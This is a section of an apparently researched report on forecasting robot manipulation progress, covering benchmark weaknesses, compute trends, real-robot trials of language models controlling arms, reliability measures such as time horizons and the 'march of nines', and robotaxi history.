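Another way to check a benchmark is to see whether a policy that obviously lacks a skill can still score well. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) built such a policy. It could not read, had no large-scale robot training, and had about 90 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for OpenVLA. It received the task's number instead of the instruction, which the rules allow because the tasks never change. On three of LIBERO's four suites, it came within one percentage point of the best published result. On the fourth, which has longer tasks, it scored 92.4%, compared with 98.8%.

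SimplerEnv had a different weakness, in that it doesn't restrict what developers may train on. The small program scored zero on it when trained on the usual recordings of real robots. But Jiang and colleagues recorded 120 demonstrations in simulation, under conditions very close to the test's, and trained an even smaller policy for each task. These policies succeeded in 91 of 96 attempts. X-VLA, a policy more than 40 times as large with broad robot training, succeeded in 92. A reader can't tell from the score alone which developer's robot could cope with a new room.

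Jiang and colleagues also examined claims of new records. On LIBERO, where 79 papers reported results in March 2026 alone, only 19.8% of the claimed records beat the previous best by provably more than chance would produce, mostly because authors publish an average without the results behind it. The average also depends on details that papers rarely mention. Yang and colleagues list three measurements of the same NVIDIA policy on the same SimplerEnv tasks, at 54%, 62% and 68%.

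A capable policy also scores well on LIBERO, so this criticism doesn't show that the leading policies are bad. It applies mostly to the older benchmarks. On clean RoboTwin 2.0, the small program scored 60% against a best score of 96%, and 73.7% of the record claims there were provably significant. RoboDojo appeared after Jiang and colleagues had finished, but its randomised scenes and tasks the policies weren't trained on should make similar shortcuts harder.

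The early part of the trend line relies on the weakest tests, because three of the four policies that held the record before June 2026 have ratings based only on LIBERO or SimplerEnv. The rise since the summer has better support, since most of it comes from randomised RoboTwin and RoboDojo.

Simulated scores can track real performance when the benchmark is built differently. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on eight basic tasks, such as picking up an object or opening a door, in a large collection of simulated rooms they had never seen. Developers could not fine-tune on the benchmark's data. The correlation between simulated scores and success on real robots was 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. NVIDIA says that the ranking on its simulated RoboLab benchmark also correlates strongly with a ranking from real-robot trials.

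If simulated and real success rates are highly correlated, simulation can be used to tell which of two policies is better, but not how often the better one works in reality. The correlation would still be perfect if every policy succeeded half as often in reality as in simulation. The real trials also tested the same simple tasks as the simulations, at about the same time. So a forecaster can reasonably use these benchmarks to judge whether policies are improving, but there is no evidence yet that any simulated score predicts when companies will put robots to work.

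### Training compute as a second predictor

Forecasts of progress in language models often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI estimated training compute for 26 manipulation models that their developers had tested on real robots, with data up to mid-2025. The largest had typically used about 1% as much compute as the largest AI models in other fields. According to the trend lines, compute grew about 4.5-fold a year from 2018 for the leading manipulation models and about fivefold a year for the leading models overall, so the gap was widening slowly.

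Many of the strongest robot models come from companies that also train much larger models. Epoch AI therefore concluded that developers had enough computing power but could not use it well on robots, probably because robot data is scarce and robot hardware limits them. If these obstacles ease, developers could scale up quickly with computers that already exist, a possible jump called a compute overhang.

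Compute has been a poor guide to which policy is better. Six policies appear both in Epoch AI's data and on the Elo scale.

| Policy | Released | Training compute (10²² operations) | General rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octo | May 2024 | 0.06 | 1242 |
| OpenVLA | June 2024 | 11 | 1302 |
| RDT-1B | October 2024 | 4.1 | 1373 |
| π0 | October 2024 | 6.1 | 1460 |
| π0.5 | April 2025 | 6.1 | 1762 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Mid-2025 | 58 | 1522 |

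π0 and its successor π0.5 used the same amount and are 302 points apart. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 used nearly ten times as much as π0.5 and is 240 points below it. Six policies can't settle the matter, and some of these differences come from fine-tuning, but within this group release date and design seem to matter more than compute.

The overhang argument has held up better. Epoch AI counts all the compute behind any model whose parameters affect the robot's movements. By that rule, a general language model that controls an arm immediately brings the compute of the largest AI models into robotics, even if nobody collects more robot data. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 both control arms, and they improved on RoboDojo faster than most specialised policies.

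In 2022, Google's PaLM-SayCan already used a large language model to choose among a robot's skills. By Epoch AI's count, it had about four times the compute of GR00T N1.5, which came three years later, making it the one major outlier in the data. Even with that much compute available in 2022, robots that could do housework did not follow. By 2026, language models could also work out many of a robot's movements, though their low scores on RoboDojo's Precision tasks suggest that fine control still holds them back.

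## Trials and demonstrations on real robots

A simulator contains only the physics its programmers include, so researchers eventually have to test their policies on real robots, though they run fewer trials there. Most policies on RoboDojo's simulated leaderboard made 6,300 attempts each. On its 18 physical tasks, Chen and colleagues tested ten policies instead of thirty and gave each one 180 attempts, ten per task.

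If a robot succeeds in five of ten attempts, its long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 76%. This makes it hard to tell two similar policies apart. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) compared two policies on five real tasks and identified the better one with confidence on only two.

### Why physical trials are slow and hard to repeat

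Resetting the objects by hand takes time, and small differences in how the operator does it can change the result. So can the lighting, the position of the cameras and the state of the table surface. Chen and colleagues built a rig that holds the arms, cameras and lights in fixed positions. Its screen shows a picture of the correct starting layout over the live camera image so the operator can line up the objects.

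Two robots of the same model can also behave differently because their parts and calibration vary. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) therefore tested its policies on two robots that had supplied none of the training data, with 60 attempts per task on each.

Testing robots takes less labour if nobody resets the scene between trials. In *ScaleEvals* (2026), a robot keeps playing with the same five to seven objects, and acrylic barriers stop it from pushing them out of reach. This works for comparing policies, but the task is no longer fixed, because each trial starts with the objects wherever the last one left them.

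Physical trials expose problems that simulators often leave out. An arm sags, so the gripper ends up lower than commanded. The alignment between camera and arm drifts. Parallax makes an object seem to be in a different place when the camera sees it from another angle. Motors overheat, and a bad command can break something. These problems are especially hard to handle for a program that has never practised on the robot it controls, such as a general language model.

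### Language models steering real arms

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of nine general language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a real two-armed robot. Most of the researchers work at Robocurve, a group that tests AI models on robots. The title refers to a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that general methods with more computing power eventually beat specialised ones.

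The six tasks came from RoboDojo: stacking bowls, putting objects in a safe and closing it, sorting objects, capping a pen, packing and pouring fruit, and standing bottles upright. Some models ran at several settings for reasoning effort or speed, which made fifteen configurations. Each configuration attempted every task 20 times, for 1,800 attempts.

At each step, the model received images from an overhead camera and a camera on each wrist, along with position readings from the arms. It could then set a target position, angle and grip for each arm, declare the task done, or give up. Software worked out the joint movements and limited how far an arm could travel in one action. Each attempt was limited to 40 actions.

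Leet and colleagues gave partial credit. In the safe task, for example, putting one object inside earned 25%, two 50%, three 75%, and closing the lid 100%. An attempt kept the credit for its best stage even if the robot later undid the work. One weakness in the design is that GPT-6 Astra graded every attempt from the video, including its own, although it did not come first.

The best models had mean scores of 45% to 48%. Gemini 4 Argon led with 48.4%, 0.13 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. The models earned most of their scores through partial progress and seldom finished a task.

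The weaker models mainly wasted actions. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol closed the gripper on nothing in 64% and 59% of their grasps, compared with 32% to 39% for Astra, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the bowl task, the bowls were wider than the gripper could open, so the robot had to pinch the bowl's thin wall. The gripper then gave almost the same reading whether it held a bowl or nothing, and the only reliable check was to try lifting. Five models did this consistently and finished the task in at least 70% of attempts. The other four finished it in at most 25%, and often let go of bowls they were already holding securely.

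When the stronger models scored badly, they had usually made a mistake they couldn't undo. They knocked objects off the table, bumped the safe shut too early, or squeezed the curved side of the pen lid so that it shot out of reach. Argon also reasoned so slowly that the arms stayed in strained positions for long periods, and sometimes an arm overheated and ended the attempt.

The failures on the bottle task were partly due to the set-up. The bottles stood so far from the robot's base that it had to stretch its arms almost fully to reach them, which left few ways to grip and turn a bottle. In 180 attempts by the nine models, the robot stood one bottle upright six times and never stood two upright.

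### Why the 54-day doubling can't continue

Leet and colleagues estimated how fast scores were rising using only configurations that had beaten all earlier ones. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these scores against the models' release dates. On this line, the score doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026.

Resampling the attempts 20,000 times and refitting the line gave a 95% interval of 36.1 to 59.5 days for the doubling time. Much of that spread comes from Argon's tiny lead. The doubling time was around 53 days in the 45% of resamples where Argon set a record, and around 42 days in the rest.

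The trend can't continue for long, because the score is a percentage and 48.4% can double only once, to 96.8%. At the fitted pace, it would pass 100% about eight weeks after Argon's release, before the end of 2026. The interval covers uncertainty about the past four months, not whether that pace can last. Leet and colleagues adapted their method from research on time horizons, which can keep doubling because tasks have no maximum length. If no model solves the bottle task, the mean score can't rise far above 83%.

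Extrapolating the odds of success, as in the rating scale for simulated benchmarks, would be more sensible. A score of 48.4% corresponds to odds of about 0.94. Repeatedly doubling the odds raises the score to 65%, 79%, 88% and then 94%, and reaching 99% takes nearly seven doublings. If the odds doubled every 54 days, that would take about a year. Nobody has measured such a pace on real robots, and the example only shows how much the forecast depends on which quantity is assumed to double.

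The best rate also rose, from 12.4 completed stages an hour to 54.4 in 57 days, and the lowest cost per stage fell from $2.36 to $0.38 in 55 days. But the fastest, cheapest and highest-scoring configurations came from three different models, and a business would need one system that is good on all three measures. Astra on its fastest service completed a stage every 1.1 minutes at $4.51 each. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the cheapest, took over four minutes per stage. Argon, the highest scorer, cost $0.97 per stage but completed only about seven an hour.

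### One model, three very different results

Leet and colleagues compare their work with two other studies in which GPT-6 Astra controlled real arms. One of them, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that Astra beat all 40 public policies on RoboDojo's simulated tasks. On physical robots, Astra repeatedly gave unreasonable or unsafe commands, some of which damaged the hardware. Nobody was hurt, but the team stopped the tests. They kept 33 attempts at 12 tasks, and only one, at stacking bowls, was a complete success. Zhang and colleagues warn that these attempts were selected, so one in 33 is not a fair estimate of Astra's success rate. The damage is still informative, because breaking a simulated robot costs nothing and may not lower the score.

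In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) got much better results from the same model. They let Astra write and run its own programs while it worked, gave it a wrist camera that measures depth, and allowed up to two hours per attempt. People judged at least 80% of attempts successful in seven of the eight set-ups. The times and costs below are averages over successful attempts only.

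| Set-up | Successes | Minutes | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling four pairs of parts | 8 of 10 | 37 | $17 |
| Building a block pyramid | 10 of 10 | 22 | $12 |
| Building two block towers | 10 of 10 | 21 | $10 |
| Building a six-block tower | 9 of 10 | 28 | $15 |
| Turning six dice to a given number | 10 of 10 | 38 | $21 |
| Throwing an object at a target | 9 of 10 | 11 | $8 |
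| Folding a towel, sequential version | 5 of 5 | 51 | $24 |
| Folding a towel, simultaneous version | 3 of 5 | 21 | $7 |

Folding a towel took 51 minutes and cost $24, too slow and expensive to be practical. Time and cost both fell when Jia and colleagues let the model send short batches of actions and reuse its measurements. On the assembly task, the average time dropped from 37 minutes to under eight and the cost from about $17 to $4, with five successes in five attempts. The faster version more than halved the average time on all five set-ups they tried.

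Astra therefore looks unsafe, mediocre or very capable depending on the study. The studies differed in their tasks, robots and time allowed. Leet and colleagues think a larger action budget would almost certainly have raised every model's completion rate, but they kept the limit because a robot that needs twenty minutes for a small job is of little practical use. Their safeguards may also have helped prevent the kind of damage Zhang and colleagues saw. A forecast based on any of these results should state how long the robot had and what tools it could use.

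### Common tests in many places

Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare when each chooses its own tasks and set-ups. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by comparing policies in pairs. Testers at seven universities used the same type of robot arm but chose their own tasks and scenes. For each comparison, a central server assigned two policies without naming them. The tester ran one straight after the other in the same scene, then recorded which did better and how far each got with the task.

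RoboArena collected 612 such comparisons among seven policies and combined them into a ranking that accounts for task difficulty. To check this ranking, the testers also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 attempts, and treated the resulting order as the true one. RoboArena's ranking was closer to this order than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. The check somewhat favours RoboArena, because the "true" order came from the same tasks and scenes as the comparisons. Still, a policy meant to work anywhere should be tested on more than 17 tasks.

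*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates as well as rankings, since a ranking alone can't show whether the best policy is any good. It also works on a much larger scale. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, testers made 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, parks, food courts and factories. The project has hired up to 30 full-time operators. It tested five vision-language-action models and three general language models without task-specific training.

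No system succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts in any of six task categories, such as opening things or handling soft objects. Testers rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10. Robots completed 31% of the tasks rated 1 to 4 and 0.4% of those rated 9 or 10. In 901 direct comparisons between a language model and a specialised policy, the language model got further in 394, the specialised policy got further in 265, and the rest were ties.

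Nguyen and colleagues then gave the five specialised policies 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, recorded where the policies would be tested. The table shows their average success rates over five tasks per robot, with up to 25 attempts per task. The SO-101 is a cheap single arm, the Franka is a research arm, the YAM has two arms, and the G1 is a humanoid.

| Policy | SO-101 | Franka | YAM | G1 |
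|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 82% | 42% | 20% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 78% | 84% | 94% | 0% |
| MolmoAct2 | 59% | 54% | 50% | 0% |
| G0.5 | 40% | 16% | 75% | 0% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 37% | 41% | 30% | 0% |

The order changes from column to column. Nguyen and colleagues measured the agreement between the four rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, and got 0.24. Each robot had its own tasks, so the differences may come from the tasks as much as from the robots. Either way, calling a policy the best means little without naming the robot and the task. Performance before the extra training was not a reliable guide to performance after it either. On the Franka, π0.5 ranked last of the five policies before the training and first afterward.

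For forecasting, the gap between the two tests matters more than how the policies ranked. With demonstrations from the same site, π0.5 succeeded in 94% of attempts on the two-armed robot. In unfamiliar places and without training on local demonstrations, no policy reached 14% on any category. The open tests included much harder tasks, so the change of setting doesn't explain the whole gap. But the gap is consistent with companies putting robots to work first where they can record demonstrations on site and keep the surroundings unchanged. The humanoid's zero scores are a reason for caution about household forecasts, since its tasks included folding a towel and loading a washing machine.

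### Whether simulated scores match real ones

Simulator developers can also check their scores against RoboArena's data. Kim and colleagues got their correlation of 0.96 by comparing simulated picking with 752 of RoboArena's picking tasks. They had fewer real attempts at opening and closing things, so those correlations are positive but less certain. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a learned simulator, a model that generates what the robot's cameras would see after each movement. The simulator's scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena's leaderboard.

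Both simulators imitate the kind of test they are compared with. RoboDojo's two leaderboards provide a harder check, because the physical tasks differ from the simulated ones and developers train each policy separately for the physical tasks. Of the ten policies on both leaderboards, π0.5 ranks first on each, but InternVLA-A1 ranks second on the real robots and eighth in simulation. The rank correlation between the two lists is about 0.58, far below the figures above.

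Even a high correlation can be less useful than it looks. Suppose a simulator gives every policy a 90% success rate at opening drawers and 10% at inserting plugs. If real robots also find drawers easy and plugs hard, the correlation will be high, but the simulator can't show which policy to use. In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) examined 51 correlations from eleven robotics papers and calculated the most a laboratory could lose by using, on each task, the policy that scored best in the stand-in for real trials. None of the 51 guarantees a result within five percentage points of the best choice. Even the highest, 0.995, allows a loss of 14.4 points.

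Those are worst cases, and actual losses were often much smaller. Viola found eight robot comparisons, mostly using simulators, that published both sets of scores. Using the stand-in's scores to pick one policy for all tasks led to a loss of less than half a point in seven of them and 8.7 points in the other. Picking a separate policy for each task was riskier, and the two largest losses were about 20 and 41 points. Each comparison covered only three to six policies.

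Simulated success rates can also be too low. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points below real success, though comparisons between policies still held. *X2Real* (2026) reports an overall correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real success, but on one task, putting glasses on a wooden shelf, a policy succeeded in 70% of real attempts and none of the simulated ones. A forecaster therefore can't estimate real success by subtracting a fixed amount from the simulated score.

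### Chores on film

Most people see robots in videos, which don't give a success rate. Benjie Holson's household challenges, nicknamed the "Robot Olympics", at least set the tasks in advance. There are five events (doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet work), each with a bronze, silver and gold challenge. If a company attempts only the chores that suit its robot, everyone can see which ones it skipped.

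The Physical Intelligence robot that completed 11 of the 15 challenges had an average success rate of about 52%. The completions are good evidence that robots can now learn many fiddly chores, but a robot that fails nearly half the time would be too unreliable to sell.

A single clip is also weak evidence of reliability. If a robot succeeds 52% of the time, a company that films five attempts has a 97% chance of recording at least one success. At a 10% success rate, it would need about 35 attempts for the same chance, which a laboratory can ordinarily complete in a week. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about their own recordings of Astra, which include a humanoid that walks to an object and picks it up. The clips show that the behaviour happened, but the team did not calculate a success rate from them.

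Research papers often state who was controlling the robot, which can be unclear from a video. *Learning from Fleet Experience*, for example, states that its policies ran without human intervention or correction. Companies have no common rule for captioning their videos, and some say that the robot is autonomous while others don't say how it was controlled. In January 2024 Elon Musk posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt, then added that the robot could not yet do this autonomously.

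A useful caption for a robot video would state whether anyone was controlling or helping the robot, how many attempts it made, whether the video is sped up, and whether the robot had trained in that room with those objects. Without knowing whether the robot had human help, a forecaster can conclude only that the hardware can make the movements. Even a video of a person steering a robot through a chore is useful, because it shows that the robot needs more than better hands to do the chore on its own.

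## From success rates to time between failures

A success rate describes one attempt at one task, but someone who buys a robot wants to know how long it will work before a person has to help. Even a robot that succeeds in 95% of its attempts will fail about ten times in a day of 200 tasks.

### How errors multiply

Most chores consist of steps that depend on one another. To put a plate in a dishwasher, a robot has to find the plate, grip it, lift it, carry it and set it in the rack. If one failed step ruins the job, the chance of finishing is the product of the chances of success on each step. Ten steps at 95% each give 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

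| Success on each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

To finish 99% of ten-step jobs, a robot needs a success rate of about 99.9% on each step. Many benchmark tasks involve one grasp and one placement, so a robot can score high on them and still often fail at whole chores.

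Errors also add up over a day of use. At 200 tasks a day, a robot with a 99% success rate fails twice a day, and one with 99.9% fails about once in five days. The best result in RoboColosseum's tests with local demonstrations, π0.5's 94% on the two-armed robot, would mean twelve failures a day. How much failures matter depends on their type, since most people would tolerate a dropped sock twice a day but not a broken glass.

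### Retries

The multiplication assumes that a failed step ends the job, and often it doesn't. Suppose a robot notices each missed grasp and tries again, and each try succeeds 95% of the time. Both tries then fail only 0.25% of the time, and a ten-step job succeeds 97.5% of the time instead of 60%. A second retry raises that to 99.9%. Recovery can therefore add more reliability than a large improvement in the policy.

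This calculation works only if a second try has as good a chance as the first. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) gives a little evidence that this can be true. A robot practised placing a cube on a tray, and attempts made straight after a failure succeeded 62% of the time, the same as placing attempts overall. At that rate, a robot would need five tries for a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and eight for 99.9%. Most failures were also minor, because the gripper let go too early and the cube landed beside the tray. The data come from only five sessions with one simple task.

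Results from software suggest that failures are not always so random. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, gives results for tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retries help only with the mixed group. The bottle task, which none of the nine language models tested by Leet and colleagues completed, seems to be a robotics example of a task that fails every time.

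Some mistakes also can't be undone. Suppose that each try at a step succeeds 95% of the time, fails harmlessly 4% of the time, and breaks or loses something 1% of the time. Even with unlimited retries, the step succeeds 95 times in 96, and a ten-step job succeeds about 90% of the time. To finish 99% of such jobs, the robot would have to make an irreversible mistake on at most about one step in a thousand. The stronger models in the trials by Leet and colleagues lost points mostly through irreversible mistakes.

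A robot also has to notice when something has gone wrong. *Reasoning on Call* (2026) adds a monitor that tracks which subtask the robot is on and calls in a language model when there is a problem. The robot policy alone succeeded in 5.9% of attempts on average, and in 14.7% once it also received past camera images. The full system succeeded in at least 96.7% of attempts on each of six tasks from RMBench, a manipulation benchmark. On rearranging blocks it succeeded every time, against 43% for a language model that controlled the arm directly, and used about a twentieth as many tokens (the units of text and images a language model processes). Correcting an error before the next subtask begins keeps it from affecting later ones, so multiplying the subtasks' success rates gives too pessimistic an estimate for systems like this one.

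### Minutes between interventions

A tester can turn a success rate into an average time between failures by dividing the length of a task by the failure rate. A robot that takes three minutes per task and succeeds 99% of the time averages 300 minutes, or five hours, between failures. At 99.9%, it averages 50 hours.

This conversion can be too generous, because starting each attempt fresh hides problems that build up. In *Habilis-β* (2026), the robot instead repeats the same task for a fixed period, typically an hour, and testers reset the scene only when they have to. They count an intervention whenever the robot exceeds the time limit for a cycle or an operator has to stop it. The count therefore includes failures that happen because objects drift out of place or the robot gets stuck and can't recover.

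*Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), a set of slides from an April talk, reports tests of four openly available vision-language-action models moving objects with the same robot. The robot needed human help about every four minutes, and the best model worked at 5% of human speed. If helping takes a minute each time, one person can look after about four such robots, which together do about a fifth of one person's work.

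A robot's speed matters less if nobody has to watch it. Epoch AI estimates that robots are three to ten times slower than people, but argues that a robot working 20 hours a day can make up for this. That argument depends on reliability, because a slow robot that stops at midnight and waits for its owner to wake up loses most of its advantage. A robot that spends three minutes on each task would do 400 tasks in 20 hours. With a 99% success rate per task, it would have about a 2% chance of finishing them all without a failure, and with a 99.9% success rate, about a 67% chance.

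### The time horizon

METR's time horizon is meant to combine reliability and task length in one number. Testers time skilled people on each task, run an AI system on the same tasks, and fit a curve in which the system's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the system a 50% chance of success.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updated the doubling time to 196.5 days for the whole period and 130.8 days since 2023. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks.

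The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) states the formula:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how strongly length affects difficulty. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task doubles the odds of failure. The 80% horizon is then h/4, and the 99% horizon is h/99.

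These numbers are unstable at the high success rates that robots need. If a system has a 50% horizon of one hour and β is 1, its 99% horizon is 36 seconds. A lower β means that length matters less, and with β at 0.5 the 99% horizon is under half a second. A different model, in which the system fails at a constant rate as it works, gives 52 seconds. All three curves agree at 50%, so a test centred on 50% can't show which one is right at 99%.

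In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), Thomas Kwa, who works on the measure, says that fitting a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults, because if 2% were broken, no system could score above 98% and every system's 99% horizon would come out as zero. Kwa adds that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and that halving human interventions may not halve the labour, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated.

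The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use that relies on reading the screen, partly because the models' visual perception was poor. Robots also depend on vision and must control an arm as well, so there is little reason to expect their horizons to match those for software.

### Making coffee by instruction

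One of the few attempts to put a physical chore on this scale began as a blog post, *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*. In it, philh walked through the flat, following instructions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave based on photographs. The model mistook a lab coat for a white appliance and a Thermos mug for a French press, and it never found the kettle.

A commenter counted three mistakes that would have ended the job without human help. An experienced person would take about seven minutes to make the coffee in an unfamiliar house, so the model made one such mistake per 2.3 minutes of human work. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the 50% horizon is the average time between them multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69), or 1.6 minutes, with a 95% interval from 33 seconds to 8 minutes. Kwa puts the horizon at about two minutes.

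A person did all the handling in that test, which is the hardest part for a robot, so a real robot with the same model in charge would probably have done worse. Later models gave mixed results when readers repeated the exercise in their own kitchens. GPT-5.5 guided one reader to a finished coffee in six minutes with a single doubtful instruction, and Gemini 3 Pro also did well. Another reader found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 failed badly. Each result comes from one run in one kitchen, so they mainly show how much a horizon estimated from a single chore can vary.

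### Why human time is a poor yardstick for physical work

The time horizon depends on longer tasks being harder. Longer software tasks usually are, but the link between length and difficulty is weaker for robots. *DSSP* (2026) reports a policy's success on RoboTwin tasks along with each task's average length in simulation steps.

| Task | Average steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Put bottles in a dustbin | 637 | 83% |
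| Stack three bowls | 476 | 80% |
| Stack two bowls | 313 | 93% |
| Put an object in a cabinet | 274 | 70% |
| Place a pair of shoes | 228 | 19% |

The shortest task is by far the hardest, and the longest is among the easiest. The researchers chose these few tasks to study memory, so they don't prove that length never matters. But the pattern also appears in RoboDojo's ratings, where Yang and colleagues found that six of the eight Long-Horizon tasks are below the best policy's level, whereas seven of the eight Open tasks, which reuse skills in unfamiliar ways, are above it.

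People also do some things quickly that are very difficult for robots. Feeling for a key in a pocket takes a person a few seconds and carrying twenty boxes across a room takes several minutes, but carrying the boxes is much easier for a robot. A chart of robot ability against human time would wrongly rank the boxes as the harder task.

METR's time horizon is also less useful for repetitive work. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. By the same rule, folding 200 shirts is a one-minute task done 200 times. A laundry would learn much more from the number of shirts a robot folds between failures than from the robot's time horizon. METR's measure suits work in which each step depends on earlier ones, such as repairing a machine, but most of the jobs that robots do now aren't like that.

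### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described improving reliability as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first nine, 99% is the second and 99.9% the third. His rule of thumb is that "every single nine is the same amount of work". On this view, a 90% demonstration completes only the first of several equal pieces of work, even though it looks nine-tenths finished.

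Karpathy's own experience shaped the rule. In about 2014 he had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in one of the cars that became Waymo's, and thought the product was very close. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Chandler six years later. Karpathy estimated from memory that the team got through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla, or one every 20 to 30 months, but said he wasn't sure of the number.

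Patel objected that much of the time spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense. General AI models now supply these, he argued, so a new robot might start with the early nines already done. Karpathy was not fully convinced, because these models still make mistakes and have gaps. The language models' results on RoboDojo give some support to both, since these models handle unfamiliar tasks well but lack the precision that the later nines would need.

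Even if the next nine of reliability takes as much work as the last, a company could reach it sooner by putting ten times as many engineers, robots and computers on the problem. Retries can also add a nine without any change to the policy, provided that the mistakes are reversible.

### From a score to a date

The rating scale that Yang and colleagues built for simulated benchmarks can be used to estimate roughly when robots might reach high reliability. On that scale, a gain of 120 points doubles the odds of success, so going from 50% to 99% takes about 800 points and going from 50% to 99.9% takes about 1,200. Each nine after the first therefore takes about 400 points. If ratings rise steadily, the nines arrive at equal intervals, which matches Karpathy's rule.

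Yang and colleagues expect RoboDojo to be saturated in September 2027, so the estimates start from then. Raising the 50% scores to 99% takes 800 points, and raising them to 99.9% takes 1,200. At 730 points a year, the best policy's pace since June 2026, these gains would take 1.1 and 1.6 years. At 171 points a year, the average across all 44 policies, they would take 4.7 and 7 years.

| Pace assumed | 50% on most tasks | 99% | 99.9% |
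|---|---|---|---|
| 730 points a year throughout | September 2027 | October 2028 | May 2029 |
| 730 until September 2027, then 171 | September 2027 | May 2032 | September 2034 |
| 171 throughout | October 2030 | Mid-2035 | Late 2037 |

The first two rows span roughly 2028 to 2034. The third is included because the September 2027 date relies on the fast pace, so a forecaster who doubts that pace should doubt it from today. At 171 points a year, each additional nine of reliability takes about 28 months, which is within the range Karpathy remembers from Tesla. At 730 points a year, it takes under seven months, and nobody has yet sustained that pace on a physical product.

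All of these dates are for simulated tasks scored with partial credit. On RoboDojo, partial credit raises the average score from 10.2% to 14.3%, so a robot that scored 99% would finish somewhat fewer than 99% of its jobs.

### What could make the dates wrong

The pace is the most obvious assumption. The 730 figure covers only about four months. The 171 figure has a 95% interval of 116 to 238 points a year, which alone puts the 99% date in the second row anywhere from early 2031 to mid-2034. A forecaster can handle this uncertainty by showing several paces, as the table does.

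A more serious weakness, and the assumption most likely to fail, is that the odds formula still holds near 100%. Yang and colleagues found that predicted scores differed from observed ones by an average of 2.9 points. That is accurate enough to tell a 50% policy from a 70% one, but not a 99% policy from a 99.9% one, since those differ by less than one point. Rare failures may also have causes that better policies don't remove, such as an ambiguous instruction, a fault in the simulator or an object that no gripper can hold. If 2% of attempts fail for reasons like these, no increase in rating will bring the score to 99%, and policies will never reach the milestones in the last two columns.

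Extrapolating the trend also assumes that developers will keep working on a benchmark, though they have less reason to once it is saturated. Policies set the recent records while they were still learning hard tasks, so the pace of those records may not apply to removing the last few failures from tasks they already do well.

The estimate also assumes that the tasks stay the same, but real homes vary more than any randomised scene. A 99% score on RoboDojo would therefore be weak evidence of how well a robot would work in an unfamiliar kitchen, where its success rate would start much lower.

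Finally, a high success rate takes many attempts to verify. If a robot makes 300 attempts without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its success rate is at least 99%. For 99.9%, the tester needs 3,000 attempts without a failure, which takes about 150 hours at three minutes each.

---

This note is for the editor and isn't part of the section. I left out METR's July 2025 comparison across domains, including its Tesla and RLBench results and doubling times. The researcher noted that METR's own copy was refused as "not to be used", with a warning against seeking it elsewhere, and that you still need to confirm it may be cited. If you confirm, the figures belong under "The time horizon".

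## What robotaxi fleets show

Robotaxi companies published test results for years before they carried passengers without a driver, and since then some have built a service and others have given up. Forecasters can therefore check whether each measure predicted which companies would succeed and what year they would start. Nobody can yet check whether a 99% score on a hard simulated benchmark leads to a useful household robot, because no policy has reached that score.

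### From desert races to fourteen cities

| When | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2004 | DARPA, the US military's research agency, holds a desert race for driverless vehicles. None finishes, and the best covers about 7 of 142 miles |
| October 2005 | Five vehicles finish a 132-mile desert course |
| November 2007 | Six vehicles finish DARPA's race through a mock town with moving traffic |
| 2009 | Google starts its self-driving car project |
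| October 2015 | Google carries a blind man through Austin with nobody else in the car |
| November 2017 | Waymo starts testing in Chandler with nobody in the driver's seat |
| October 2020 | Waymo opens the Chandler service to the public |
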